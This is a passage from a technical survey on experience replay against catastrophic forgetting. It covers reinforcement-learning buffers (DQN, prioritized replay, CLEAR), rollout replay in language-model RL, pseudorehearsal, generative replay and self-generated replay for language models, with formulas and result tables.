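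This line of research developed separately from the psychologists' work on rehearsal. Lin wanted robots to learn from fewer trials, and his 1992 article cites none of the rehearsal studies published by then. The two lines of work were still separate in 2018, when Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues observed in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* that reinforcement learning researchers had used buffers mostly to learn single tasks from less data and had largely ignored them as a remedy for forgetting.

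### The deep Q-network

In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, combined Q-learning with a deep network that learned Atari games from screen images and the score. The deep Q-network, or DQN, did better than the best earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games. Its training loop works like this:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q, or occasionally a random one to explore.
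2. It stores the transition in a buffer that holds the latest million and overwrites the oldest.
3. After every four new transitions, it draws 32 from the buffer, each equally likely.
4. It computes targets for these 32 and takes one gradient step to reduce the squared error.

The loss, averaged over the drawn transitions, is

L(θ) = average of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

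Here θ is the current weights and θ⁻ is an older copy that the program refreshes only periodically. Without this copy, an update that raises Q(s, a) often also raises the estimates for the next state, which raises the target, so the values can oscillate or grow without limit.

Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for the buffer. First, each transition contributes to several updates, eight on average with these settings. Second, random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive frames, which makes the updates less erratic. Third, the buffer mixes data from many past versions of the policy, which reduces feedback between behaviour and training. For example, if the action with the highest estimated value switches from left to right, new data come mostly from the right-hand side of the screen, and a network trained only on those data can get stuck or diverge.

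Mnih and colleagues also trained versions of DQN without replay, and these performed worse. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes the deterioration as severe. Removing the buffer removes reuse, shuffling and averaging over past policies together, so this experiment cannot show which mattered most.

It also doesn't show whether a network forgets one game while learning the next, because a separate network learned each game. A single network trained on the games in turn would have had little protection against forgetting. Training on one game lasted 50 million frames and the buffer held only the latest 2% of them, so a new game would have pushed out every transition from the old one early in the new game's training.

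### Replaying surprising transitions more often

Uniform sampling is as likely to replay a familiar transition as an informative one. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with a chain of n states in which one wrong action ends the attempt. An agent acting at random reaches the reward with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so failures far outnumber the few valuable transitions. An idealised program that always replayed the most useful transition learned exponentially faster than one that sampled uniformly.

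A real program cannot know which transition that is. Schaul and colleagues used the size of the temporal-difference error as a substitute, since a large error marks an outcome that the network predicted badly. Transition i has priority p_i = |δ_i| + ε, where the small constant ε keeps every priority above zero. The probability of drawing it is

P(i) = p_i^α / (sum of p_k^α over all stored transitions k)

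Prioritized experience replay draws transition i from the buffer with probability proportional to p_i^α, where p_i is based on the size of the transition's temporal-difference error. Setting α = 0 makes sampling uniform, and a larger α favors transitions with large errors more strongly. An alternative version limits the influence of outliers by setting p_i to 1 divided by the transition's rank when the buffer is sorted by error, largest first. New transitions enter with the highest priority so that the agent trains on each at least once.

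Unequal drawing changes the average that the network learns. If an action succeeds one time in ten and the agent keeps replaying the success, it will overestimate the action. Importance weights correct for this by shrinking the updates from transitions that the program draws often. In a buffer of N transitions, the weight is

w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

divided by the largest such weight, so that no update grows. With β = 1 the correction is complete. Schaul and colleagues started at β = 0.4 for this version, with α = 0.6, and raised β to 1 over the course of training, because they expected a small bias to matter little while the policy was still changing.

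If two transitions have errors of 1 and 0.1, the program draws the first about four times as often, since 10^0.6 is 3.98. At β = 0.4, each update on the first gets 58% of the weight of an update on the second, so the first has 2.3 times the influence that its error alone would give it. At β = 1 this extra influence disappears, and the network takes many small steps on the first transition instead of a few large ones.

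Prioritized replay improved DQN's score on 41 of 49 games and raised its median score from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play is 0% and human level is 100%. With Double DQN, a stronger version of DQN, it raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128%. Prioritized replay also made learning about twice as fast.

Schaul and colleagues also tested the method on a classifier. They removed 99% of the training images of five digits, and prioritized sampling did nearly as well as a baseline in which the rare digits were identified in advance and weighted 100 times as heavily. This suits the class imbalance of a small rehearsal buffer, but the method can miss forgetting because it updates a transition's stored error only when it replays that transition. If the network's error on a transition is low at first and later rises through forgetting, the priority stays low. Maximally interfered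 retrieval instead recomputes the loss on its candidates at every step.

### Buffer size and the age of the data

For years most agents kept DQN's buffer size of a million transitions. Changing only the buffer's size also changes how old its data are, so Fedus and colleagues, in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), varied size and age separately in Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. They measured age as the number of weight updates since the oldest policy in the buffer was in use. The table shows the median percentage change in performance on 14 Atari games, relative to Rainbow's usual setting.

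| Age of oldest policy (updates) | 100,000 stored | 316,228 | 1,000,000 | 3,162,278 | 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000,000 | −74.9 | −76.6 | −77.4 | −72.1 | −54.6 |
| 2,500,000 | −78.1 | −73.9 | −56.8 | −16.7 | +28.7 |
| 250,000 | −70.0 | −57.4 | 0.0 | +13.0 | +18.3 |
| 25,000 | −31.9 | +12.4 | +16.9 | – | – |

The agent performed better with a larger buffer when the age of the oldest data was held fixed, except in some of the worst-performing settings. At a fixed buffer size, it generally performed better with fresher data. With a buffer of ten million transitions, however, it performed best when the oldest data were 2.5 million updates old rather than 250,000.

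Along a row, both the buffer size and the amount of new data collected per update change. Dividing the buffer size by the age gives the number of new transitions per update, which is 4 in the usual setting but 40 for a buffer of ten million at the same age. Three settings in the table keep the usual four transitions per update, with buffers of 100,000, one million and ten million, and their results are −31.9, 0.0 and +28.7. At this constant rate of data collection, a larger buffer improved performance even though it held older data.

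All of these experiments concern agents that learn one game at a time. Recent data can be varied enough to break up correlations within one task, but preventing forgetting across tasks requires data from tasks that the agent no longer performs, however long ago it stopped. A buffer that always discards its oldest transitions can therefore break up correlations well and still fail completely to prevent forgetting.

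### CLEAR and forgetting across tasks

David Isele and Akansel Cosgun had already used replay against forgetting in a 2018 paper, but only on toy problems. Rolnick and colleagues tested it on a much larger scale with a method called CLEAR (Continual Learning with Experience And Replay). CLEAR needs no information about which task the agent is performing or when tasks change. Half of each training batch is normally new experience, and the other half comes from a buffer filled by reservoir sampling.

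CLEAR trains a policy π(a | h), which gives the probability of each action, and a value function V(h), which predicts future reward, where h is the network's internal summary of the situation. An earlier policy μ chose the actions in old experience, so averaging the rewards that followed would measure how good μ was rather than π.

To correct for this, CLEAR uses V-Trace, an existing algorithm that weights each stored action by how much more or less likely the current policy is to choose it:

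ρ_t = min( ρ̄, π(a_t | h_t) / μ(a_t | h_t) )

If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.1, the weight is 0.2. In the opposite case the ratio is 5, and the cap ρ̄ keeps a few such actions from dominating the update. A similar weight c_t, with its own cap c̄, controls how far later rewards influence the estimate for an earlier step. The corrected value target for step s, using the next n steps, is

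v_s = V(h_s) + sum over t from s to s + n − 1 of γ^(t−s) · (c_s · … · c_(t−1)) · ρ_t · [ r_t + γ · V(h_(t+1)) − V(h_t) ]

The value loss is the squared difference between V(h_s) and v_s. The policy loss raises the probability of actions that turned out better than V predicted and lowers that of actions that turned out worse:

L_policy = −ρ_s · log π(a_s | h_s) · ( r_s + γ · v_(s+1) − V(h_s) )

CLEAR applies these losses to new and replayed experience alike, along with a small term that discourages the policy from becoming too certain. For replayed experience it adds two cloning losses, which tie the network to its own earlier outputs:

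L_policy-cloning = sum over actions a of μ(a | h) · log( μ(a | h) / π(a | h) )

L_value-cloning = | V(h) − V_stored(h) |²

This is distillation from stored outputs, the technique that Dark Experience Replay later applied to image classifiers. The order of μ and π in the first formula matters because the loss becomes very large if the current policy gives almost no probability to an action that the old policy used. Rolnick and colleagues also suggest that cloning helps V-Trace, because if the policy stays close to its past versions, the ratios π/μ stay moderate and the corrected updates vary less.

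"Experience Replay for Continual Learning" tested CLEAR on three tasks in a simulated 3D world, training the agent on them one at a time in a repeating cycle. The table gives the average reward over all of training, so forgetting and slow learning both lower the score. Separate training used one network per task, and simultaneous training mixed all three tasks throughout.

| Training method | Keys and doors | Collect objects in rooms | Explore object locations |
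|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, no replay | 10.87 | 5.01 | 17.99 |
| CLEAR, 25% replay | 17.86 | 7.83 | 30.28 |
| CLEAR, 50% replay | 18.13 | 8.00 | 31.40 |
| CLEAR, 50% replay, no cloning | 16.63 | 7.79 | 28.66 |
| CLEAR, 100% replay | 13.39 | 7.48 | 31.09 |
| Separate | 19.91 | 8.79 | 29.24 |
| Simultaneous | 20.56 | 8.81 | 32.35 |

Separate and simultaneous training gave similar results, so the tasks hardly conflicted, and the large drop under sequential training came from forgetting. CLEAR closed between 75% and 93% of the gap between sequential and simultaneous training. Without the cloning losses it still closed 59% to 74%, so most of the benefit came from replay with the V-Trace correction. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that CLEAR virtually eliminates forgetting. Their curves support this better than the averages do, because the curves show little if any drop when the task switches.

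A replay fraction of 25% was enough to remove most of the forgetting. Training on replay alone prevented it very well but slowed learning, most visibly on the keys-and-doors task. Rolnick and colleagues tested plasticity directly by inserting a fourth task at different points in the cycle. The agent learned this task equally well whenever it appeared if half of each batch was new experience. With replay alone, performance was markedly worse the later the task appeared, because it then made up a smaller share of the buffer.

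The buffer could be much smaller than the agent's total experience of 900 million frames:

| Buffer capacity | Keys and doors | Collect objects in rooms | Explore object locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 million frames | 18.13 | 8.00 | 31.40 |
| 50 million frames | 18.21 | 7.99 | 30.82 |
| 5 million frames | 18.07 | 8.00 | 30.33 |

Even with the smallest buffer, which had room for one frame in 180, the agent lost at most 3.4% of the average reward. The curves showed some forgetting, perhaps because the network overfitted the few frames it kept replaying. At five million frames for three tasks, this buffer was still large by the standards of image benchmarks, though neighbouring frames are largely redundant. The agent also returned to each task several times, adding new examples to the buffer, so the result may not hold for tasks it performs only once.

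On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR with 25% replay did slightly better than Progress & Compress and significantly better than elastic weight consolidation. Both of these other methods protect weights that matter for earlier tasks and require information about when one task ends and another begins. Rolnick and colleagues acknowledge that cloning could do harm if the available actions changed during training. This limitation is similar to Lin's condition that the laws of the environment stay the same.

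### Replaying rollouts when training language models

Researchers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers, or rollouts, to each problem, and a program checks them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually rescaled. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so before rescaling a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has −0.25. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

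Generating the answers takes a lot of computing time, yet standard GRPO uses each one for a single update and then discards it, as the agents Lin criticised did with their transitions. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, keep rollouts in a buffer and add some to each batch of new ones. They favour rollouts with large advantages of either sign, which on a hard problem means the rare correct answers, and delete any rollout older than a set number of training steps. Their method did better than both GRPO and simpler replay across three sizes of the Qwen3 model and five mathematics benchmarks. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the formulas of Schaul and colleagues.

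Other methods differ in what they replay and when. *Buffer Matters* (2026) describes ARPO as replaying stored answers with a non-zero reward only when every new answer in the batch has scored zero, which leaves no differences in reward to learn from. *RLEP* (2025) trains a model until it stops improving, collects answers from it, and then restarts training from scratch with these answers mixed into the new ones. The second run converges faster. *ExGRPO* (2025) favours past answers that match the model's current ability. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), which rollouts are worth replaying remains an open question.

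*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes an extreme case of reuse. One model trained for 1,000 steps on mathematics problems and generated 4,096 answers at each step. The researchers saved the answers and used them, in their original order, for a separate training run of 1,000 updates. This run only raised the probability of recorded text and needed no new answers.

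Training on old rollouts can reduce a language model's accuracy, because its outputs can change considerably after a few updates. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested as the number of updates per round of generation rose from 4 to 16. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) avoids the problem by continuously sending new weights to the generating machines, so the answers come from a nearly current model. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reuses individual decisions at critical points, since a complete old answer may no longer fit how the current model reasons.

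*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) identifies more precisely what goes wrong when GRPO trains on old rollouts. GRPO divides each token's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that generated it, and normally limits the influence of tokens whose ratio falls outside 0.8 to 1.2. When the rollouts are old, this limit removes much of the useful signal. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning, so the old rollouts were still useful for training. The instability came from one kind of update, which lowers the probability of poor answers that are very unlike anything the current model would write.

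These papers mainly aim for efficiency and stability. *ReFlow* (2026), for example, uses replay to reduce the need for new rollouts and adjusts the pace of generation to keep the data from growing too old. Accuracy on mathematics problems after training on such problems measures learning, not forgetting. A test of forgetting would check abilities that the model had before this training, such as translation, and compare how much they decline with and without replay.

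There is also little reason to expect these buffers to protect such abilities. Rollouts from a mathematics run contain only mathematics, so L_old covers nothing the model learned earlier from other text. The rollouts could serve as rehearsal if a model trained on mathematics and then on another subject, but an age limit like the one Yoo and colleagues use would delete them soon after the switch. CLEAR can keep very old experience because it corrects for the change in policy and keeps the network's outputs close to its former ones.

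## Replaying generated samples instead of stored ones

The replay methods described so far need a record of real data, which takes up space and may no longer be available. But a trained network's weights contain information about its old data, and a program can turn some of that information back into training samples. Anthony Robins tested a very simple way of doing this, called pseudorehearsal, in the 1995 paper that introduced sweep rehearsal.

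### Random inputs with the network's own answers

Before the network learns a new item, the program feeds it random inputs and records the outputs. Each input and its recorded output form a pseudoitem. The network then trains on the new item together with a few pseudoitems. The program draws these afresh for every pass, just as sweep rehearsal does with real items.

Robins compared populations of 8, 32 and 128 pseudoitems. Pseudorehearsal reduced the damage to the original items, even though the pseudoitems' random inputs were unrelated to them. Larger populations gave better protection, and a linear network with 32 inputs shows why. Eight pseudoitems fix its outputs along at most eight of the 32 independent directions in which inputs can vary, so new learning can freely change the outputs along the rest. If the inputs of 32 pseudoitems are linearly independent, they fix the whole network.

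Robins explained the result by describing a network as a function that training fixes at certain points. Pseudoitems sample the function the network has already learned at random inputs. Keeping the function's outputs unchanged at enough of these inputs also keeps them roughly unchanged at the real items in between.

On this account, random inputs protect the function only where they fall, so the method should help little when the real inputs occupy a small, highly structured part of the space, as photographs do among all possible arrangements of pixels. It should also hinder new learning, because pseudoitems preserve the old function even where the new data require it to change.

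The two-weight example from the introduction shows this drawback. After task A, both weights are 0.5. Suppose the two inputs of each pseudoitem are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the pseudoitems together count as much as task B's sample. Training on B then ends at weights of about (0.86, 0.32). The output for A is 1.18, better than the 1.5 that results without rehearsal, but the output for B is only 0.86. Replaying A's real sample would have brought both outputs to exactly 1. Some of the pseudoitems have the same input as B, (1, 0), and they train the network to keep its old output of 0.5 there, even though no task A sample required that output.

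### The hippocampus and interleaved learning

In the same year, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain uses replay to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Damage to the hippocampus severely impairs the learning of new facts and events. It also erases memories from the weeks, months or sometimes years before the injury, but older memories survive. The hippocampus therefore seems to hold memories only until the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can support them alone.

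According to the theory, the hippocampus quickly stores each experience as a pattern of activity that overlaps little with the others. It later reactivates the pattern when the memory is needed and during rest or sleep. Each reactivation recreates the experience in the neocortex and slightly changes the connections there. The neocortex learns slowly because it has to find the structure that many experiences share, and large changes for one experience would disrupt what it has learned from others.

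McClelland and colleagues illustrated this with a network, first built by David Rumelhart, that learned facts about living things. Given an input such as "robin can", it had to activate "grow", "move" and "fly". After 500 passes through the facts, they taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they presented only the penguin, the network learned quickly, but its answers for other birds got much worse, and it began to respond to all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as if they could swim but not fly. Mixing the penguin with the old facts, at the same learning rate, slowed learning but barely changed the old answers.

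Recordings from rats support part of the theory. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at once while rats explored an enclosure. Neurons that had fired together during exploration tended to fire together again later, while the rats rested or slept somewhere else. They had not shown this pattern during sleep before the exploration, so the exploration had apparently produced it. At the time, there was little direct evidence that this activity also recreated experiences in the neocortex.

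The theory also accounts for the timing of memory loss. In a 1992 experiment, Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow shocked rats in an unfamiliar enclosure and destroyed their hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. Rats operated on after one day showed hardly any fear when they returned to the enclosure, and fear increased with the delay before surgery. If the memory had simply faded, a longer delay should not have increased the fear.

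To simulate this, McClelland and colleagues trained a small network once per simulated day on 20 random associations, which stood for the rat's other experiences, and on one new association supplied by the hippocampus. The network's recall of the new association improved over the simulated month at about the same rate as fear increased in the operated rats. They tuned the learning rate to fit the data, so the match shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't confirm it.

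In this simulation, the 20 old associations remained available whatever happened to the hippocampus. McClelland and colleagues suggested that a real brain might encounter old material again in the world, recall it while awake or reactivate it during sleep, but they did not model any of these sources.

### Two networks that exchange pseudopatterns

French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, argued that learning slowly does not prevent forgetting unless old material is mixed in with the new. He trained a small network on 12 patterns and then on two new ones chosen to conflict with them, using learning rates as low as 0.0001. At every rate, the network then reproduced at most one of the original 12 correctly, and relearning them took as long as learning them the first time.

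French presented this as a correction to McClelland and colleagues, but they had also held that new material must be mixed with old. Their account did not explain where the old material would come from, and French used Robins's method to supply it. He noted that people can still recognise a giraffe after years without seeing one, so the brain must be able to maintain old knowledge without fresh examples.

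His model has two networks, one for learning new patterns and one for long-term storage. To learn a pattern, it works as follows:

1. The program feeds random inputs to the storage network and records its outputs. He called these pairs pseudopatterns.
2. The learning network trains on the new pattern and the pseudopatterns together until it has learned them all.
3. The program copies the learning network's weights into the storage network, and the model is ready for the next pattern.

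French tested the model on the voting records of 20 members of the US Congress, presented one at a time. The network had to identify each member's party from 16 votes, and an answer counted as correct only if the output was within 0.2 of the target. After learning all 20 members, an ordinary network answered correctly for about 40% of them. Training on five pseudopatterns with each new member raised this to 65%, and training on 50 raised it to 85%. Forgetting also became more gradual, so the network no longer remembered only the most recent members well.

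Copying weights makes the storage network little more than a frozen earlier version of the learning network, and it is hard to imagine the brain copying weights. French therefore also tested a version in which the learning network transferred its knowledge back to the storage network through pseudopatterns it generated, which allowed the two networks to differ in size.

This version first learned to classify 20 mushrooms as edible or poisonous, then learned 20 others that closely resembled them but mostly had the opposite classification. With 40 pseudopatterns in each direction, it still classified 78% of the first set correctly, compared with 49% for an ordinary network. It relearned the first set in 43 passes, compared with 88 for the ordinary network. The transfer loses some information because random inputs sample each network only approximately. More pseudopatterns reduce the loss, but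 French found that too many could keep the learning network from ever learning the whole set.

### Deep generative replay

French's networks had at most a few dozen inputs. For images, random inputs are nearly always noise, so replay needs a second model that can produce plausible images. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) paired a classifier, which they called the solver, with an image generator. They were partly inspired by experiments in which stimulating memory traces in the hippocampus created false memories. This suggested to them that the hippocampus resembles a generative model more than a replay buffer. A year earlier, Decebal Mocanu and colleagues had used a simpler generative model for replay.

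The generator was a generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of a network G that turns random numbers z into images and a network D that estimates the probability that an image is real. The two train against each other on the objective

min over G, max over D: average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z

D learns to tell real images from generated ones, while G learns to produce images that D classifies as real. The experiments used WGAN-GP, a variant with a different objective that produces better images.

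For each task after the first, training has four steps:

1. The old generator produces images that resemble those from all earlier tasks.
2. The old solver labels them.
3. A new solver trains on the new task's images with their real labels and on the generated images with the old solver's labels.
4. A new generator trains on the same mixture of real and generated images, so that it can produce samples of every task so far. The program can then discard the real images.

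If r is the weight of the new data and x′ a generated image, the loss for the solver on task i is

L(θ_i) = r · L_new(θ_i) + (1 − r) · average over x′ of L( S(x′; θ_i), S(x′; θ_(i−1)) )

where S(x′; θ) is the solver's output with weights θ. This is the replay objective from the introduction, with generated inputs and the old solver's answers in place of L_old. Both can be wrong, since an image may not resemble the old data and the old solver may mislabel it.

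Shin and colleagues tested the method on MNIST split into five pairs of digits. Without replay, the solver completely forgot the earlier digits. When it replayed generated images, it learned to distinguish all ten digits, and its accuracy came close to that of a solver that replayed the real images.

They also replayed random noise labelled by the old solver, which is essentially Robins's method applied to images, but this did not prevent forgetting. The labels still covered all the old digits, so the right mix of labels was not enough. This agrees with Robins's account, because noise tests the network's function on inputs where no digits appear.

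In another test, the network learned MNIST and then photographs of house numbers, or the reverse. Replaying generated images preserved accuracy on the first dataset as well as replaying real ones did. Accuracy on the second was slightly lower with replay than without it, which reflects the usual loss of plasticity. When Shin and colleagues split the house numbers into groups of digits, performance dropped somewhat, and they said the method's main weakness was that it depends on the generator's quality. They also recommended the method for cases where privacy rules out keeping old data, though a generator can memorise and reveal training images.

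### How generator errors build up

Generated images of a task change each time a new generator learns from the previous one's output, whereas stored images stay the same. Only the first generator trains on real images from task 1, so after T tasks, the information about that task has been copied T − 1 times.

As a rough illustration, suppose each round preserves 99% of what the generator learned about task 1. After 15 tasks, 0.99¹⁴ or 87% remains, and after 100 tasks only 0.99⁹⁹ or 37%. The mix of images can also drift. If one generator happens to produce too few sevens, the next learns that sevens are rare, and there is no real data to correct it. A kind of image that disappears from the generated data cannot return. Labeling errors can also carry over, because each solver learns from its predecessor's answers.

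An experiment by Shin and colleagues suggests that the loss of accuracy per round can be small. They trained one solver on all ten digits, then trained a series of new solvers from scratch, each using only samples from the previous generator and solver. Accuracy on real test images was 98.81% for the first solver and 98.56% for the fifth. But the digits are simple, and the generators had no new task to learn.

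The decline is much faster when every step brings a new task. In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020) trained networks on a 100-task version of Permuted MNIST, which rearranges the pixels of digit images. For the first ten tasks, standard generative replay performed best among the methods that did not store data, but its accuracy fell rapidly after about 15 tasks, and synaptic intelligence, a method that protects important weights, overtook it.

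On CIFAR-100, divided into ten groups of ten classes, generative replay failed even when the network was given the group each test image came from. It did worse than sequential training without any replay, because the generated images were too poor to represent the old classes.

### Brain-inspired replay

van de Ven and colleagues first examined how good the generated samples need to be. Their generator was a variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder compresses an image into 100 numbers, each with some random variation, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. The loss has two parts:

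L_generator = L_reconstruction + L_latent

L_reconstruction measures how far the result is from the original image. L_latent keeps the 100 numbers close to a standard bell curve, so the program can later draw new ones from that curve and decode them into new images.

On MNIST split into pairs of digits, shrinking the VAE's hidden layers from 400 units to 10 produced visibly poor digits but reduced accuracy only moderately. Even replaying just one generated image for every 128 real ones did better than any method without replay when the network had to tell all ten digits apart.

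That figure understates the influence of replay, however. The experiment weighted the new and replayed losses by the number of tasks N:

L = (1/N) · L_new + (1 − 1/N) · L_replay

L_replay is an average, so its weight in the loss does not depend on the number of replayed images. During the fifth task, the single replayed image had four times the weight of the 128 new images combined. The result therefore shows that replay can take very little computing time, but not that old data can have little weight in the loss.

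Poor samples were enough partly because the network only had to retain what it had already learned. When van de Ven and colleagues reset its weights before every task, so that it had to relearn the old digits from the generated images, a few poor samples were no longer enough.

For harder problems, they changed standard generative replay in five ways:

- **One network for both jobs.** The classifier also serves as the VAE's encoder, and a decoder runs backwards from its top layer. This removes the need to train a separate generator.
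- **Choice of class.** Each class has its own bell curve for the 100 numbers, with a mean and spread that the network learns. The program can therefore request a particular class.
- **Gating.** For each task or class, the program switches off a different random set of units in the decoder, which reduces interference between classes during generation. Classification does not use the decoder, so the network needs no information about the task at test time.
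- **Internal replay.** The decoder produces the features that the early layers would compute from an image, and never produces the pixels. The replayed features enter the network above those layers.
- **Distillation.** The old network labels each generated sample with probabilities for all classes, so an ambiguous sample does not count fully as one class.

For distillation, they divided the logits by a "temperature" of 2 before turning them into probabilities. In the earlier cat photograph example, this changes the probabilities for cat, dog and lorry from 73%, 27% and 0.2% to 60%, 37% and 3%.

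Internal replay requires early layers that do not change, because a replayed feature is only useful if the same image would still produce it. For CIFAR-100, van de Ven and colleagues pretrained these layers on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset, and then froze them. They gave all the competing methods the same pretrained layers, so the comparison was fair. Frozen layers would probably work less well on new data that looked very different from ordinary photographs.

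With these changes, generative replay did better than synaptic intelligence on Permuted MNIST. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 90.4%. On CIFAR-100, where the network had to choose among all 100 classes, the combination reached 34.4%. This was the best result without stored data that van de Ven and colleagues knew of, but it was well below joint training.

Removing the changes one at a time showed that internal replay contributed most. Every change was necessary for full performance on the two harder tests except merging the generator and classifier, which mainly improved efficiency. The combined effect of the changes was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

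Whether the brain replays in this way remains uncertain. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* proposes that the brain consolidates categories by replaying new, typical examples. Storing each of the thousands of experiences behind a category would be impractical, and typical examples may be more useful for recognising new cases.

### Language models that sample their own replay text

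An image classifier needs a decoder or a separate generator to produce old samples. A language model can produce them itself, because it learns the probability of each next token during training, and sampling one token after another produces text like its training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) replaced stored text with text generated this way.

They first trained a model with two million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate problems and answers from the earlier tasks. Without replay, learning each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the previous one, but replaying the generated problems eliminated this forgetting.

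This is a short sequence. By the end of the fourth task, the addition problems had gone through only three rounds of copying, whereas the image generators of van de Ven and colleagues began to have problems after about 15 tasks. Most of the other experiments by Marek and colleagues involve a single new task, so they don't show how errors build up in language models over many stages.

In a larger test on ordinary text, a model with 205 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages and then on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Replay greatly reduced forgetting, and the model's own samples worked as well as the real web pages. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, learned less of the mathematics and forgot more, so restricting how much a model can learn does not necessarily prevent forgetting.

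Models tuned to follow instructions pose a further problem because they have learned to answer users' prompts, and it is hard to assemble prompts that cover everything a model learned in pretraining. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, only the marker that opens a text. The model generated text like its pretraining data, including what looked like a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

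They then finetuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They measured forgetting by averaging its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Besides replaying the model's own samples, they tried proxy replay, which used the public training data of another model, OLMo 3, because Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data. Proxy replay helped with some losses but not with others.

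### Matching the old model's predictions

Marek and colleagues compared two losses for the replayed text: the ordinary next-token loss and CLEAR's policy-cloning loss, with tokens in place of actions. The second loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the probability π(v) that the old model gives each possible next token v with the new model's probability. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ.

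In the Verilog experiment, the KL loss almost completely prevented forgetting, both with the model's own samples and with the OLMo text. Next-token loss on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay.

The likely reason is that next-token loss trains the model to imitate the substitute text. Suppose that in some context the old model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but in the substitute text they follow 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. Next-token loss pulls the model towards the substitute text's frequencies, although this has nothing to do with learning Verilog or keeping old knowledge. The KL loss keeps it at the old model's probabilities. The text then only supplies contexts in which to compare the new model with the old one, much as Robins's random inputs did, so it matters less whether the other model's data match the original.

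On the model's own samples, the two losses have the same gradient on average, because the old model sampled each token v with probability π(v). Next-token loss is noisier because it treats the sampled token as the only right answer. It pushes even a model that has forgotten nothing towards that token. These pushes cancel out only over many samples, whereas KL loss produces none when the old and new models' predictions agree. In the earlier test with web pages and mathematics, next-token loss did only slightly worse than KL.

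### Spare capacity and learning rate

Even good replay cannot prevent forgetting if a model has no spare capacity for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues trained two models with six million parameters each on a mixture of mostly English and some Spanish, then finetuned them on Spanish with the KL loss on self-generated text. The model first trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline for using computing time efficiently, improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other was first trained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion in total, and it got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish.

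Language models can store an estimated two to four bits per parameter, so a model of this size can hold only about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Once training has used nearly all of that capacity, new knowledge has to displace old. This resembles the one-weight example in the introduction, where no value suited both tasks and λ could only set the compromise between them. Strong replay reduced forgetting in the heavily trained models, but some of them then failed to reach the target loss on Spanish within 100 passes.

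In the same comparison, among models that predicted their pretraining text equally well, the larger ones forgot less, with or without replay, though adding replay made a bigger difference than adding parameters. This matters because developers often train small models far beyond the efficient point to make them cheap to run, sometimes on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and training length rather than measuring it directly. Outside the Verilog test, all their models were far smaller than those in commercial use.

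The learning rate, or step size, also affects forgetting. In further experiments with six-million-parameter models, a low rate during finetuning reduced forgetting, but the models needed more steps to reach the same loss on the new language. Below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. A high rate during pretraining also reduced forgetting, possibly because it leads to weights at which small changes do less harm.

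Replay let the model finetune at a high learning rate without the severe forgetting that this rate otherwise caused. Each batch mixed old and new text, and training used an ordinary next-token loss. The model reached the target loss in less time than one that relied on a low learning rate to protect its old knowledge, even though part of every batch was old text.

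## How many stored samples image classifiers need

Van de Ven and colleagues reached 34.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without storing any images. A network that replays real images can match that by storing about five per class. Such figures vary widely with the dataset, the amount of training and what the network must do at test time.

### One image per class

The smallest buffers in regular use come from *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, a 2019 paper in which plain replay outperformed GEM and A-GEM. Its networks made one pass through a sequence of tasks and were given the task identity with each test image. The results cover 17 tasks per dataset, with five classes per task for CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet (photographs in 100 classes) and ten for CUB (photographs of 200 bird species). Each training step combined ten new images with ten from the buffer, which had equal space for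 each class.

| Stored images per class | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 34.7% | 55.7% |
| 1 | 56.2% | 49.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 60.9% | 53.5% | 71.4% |
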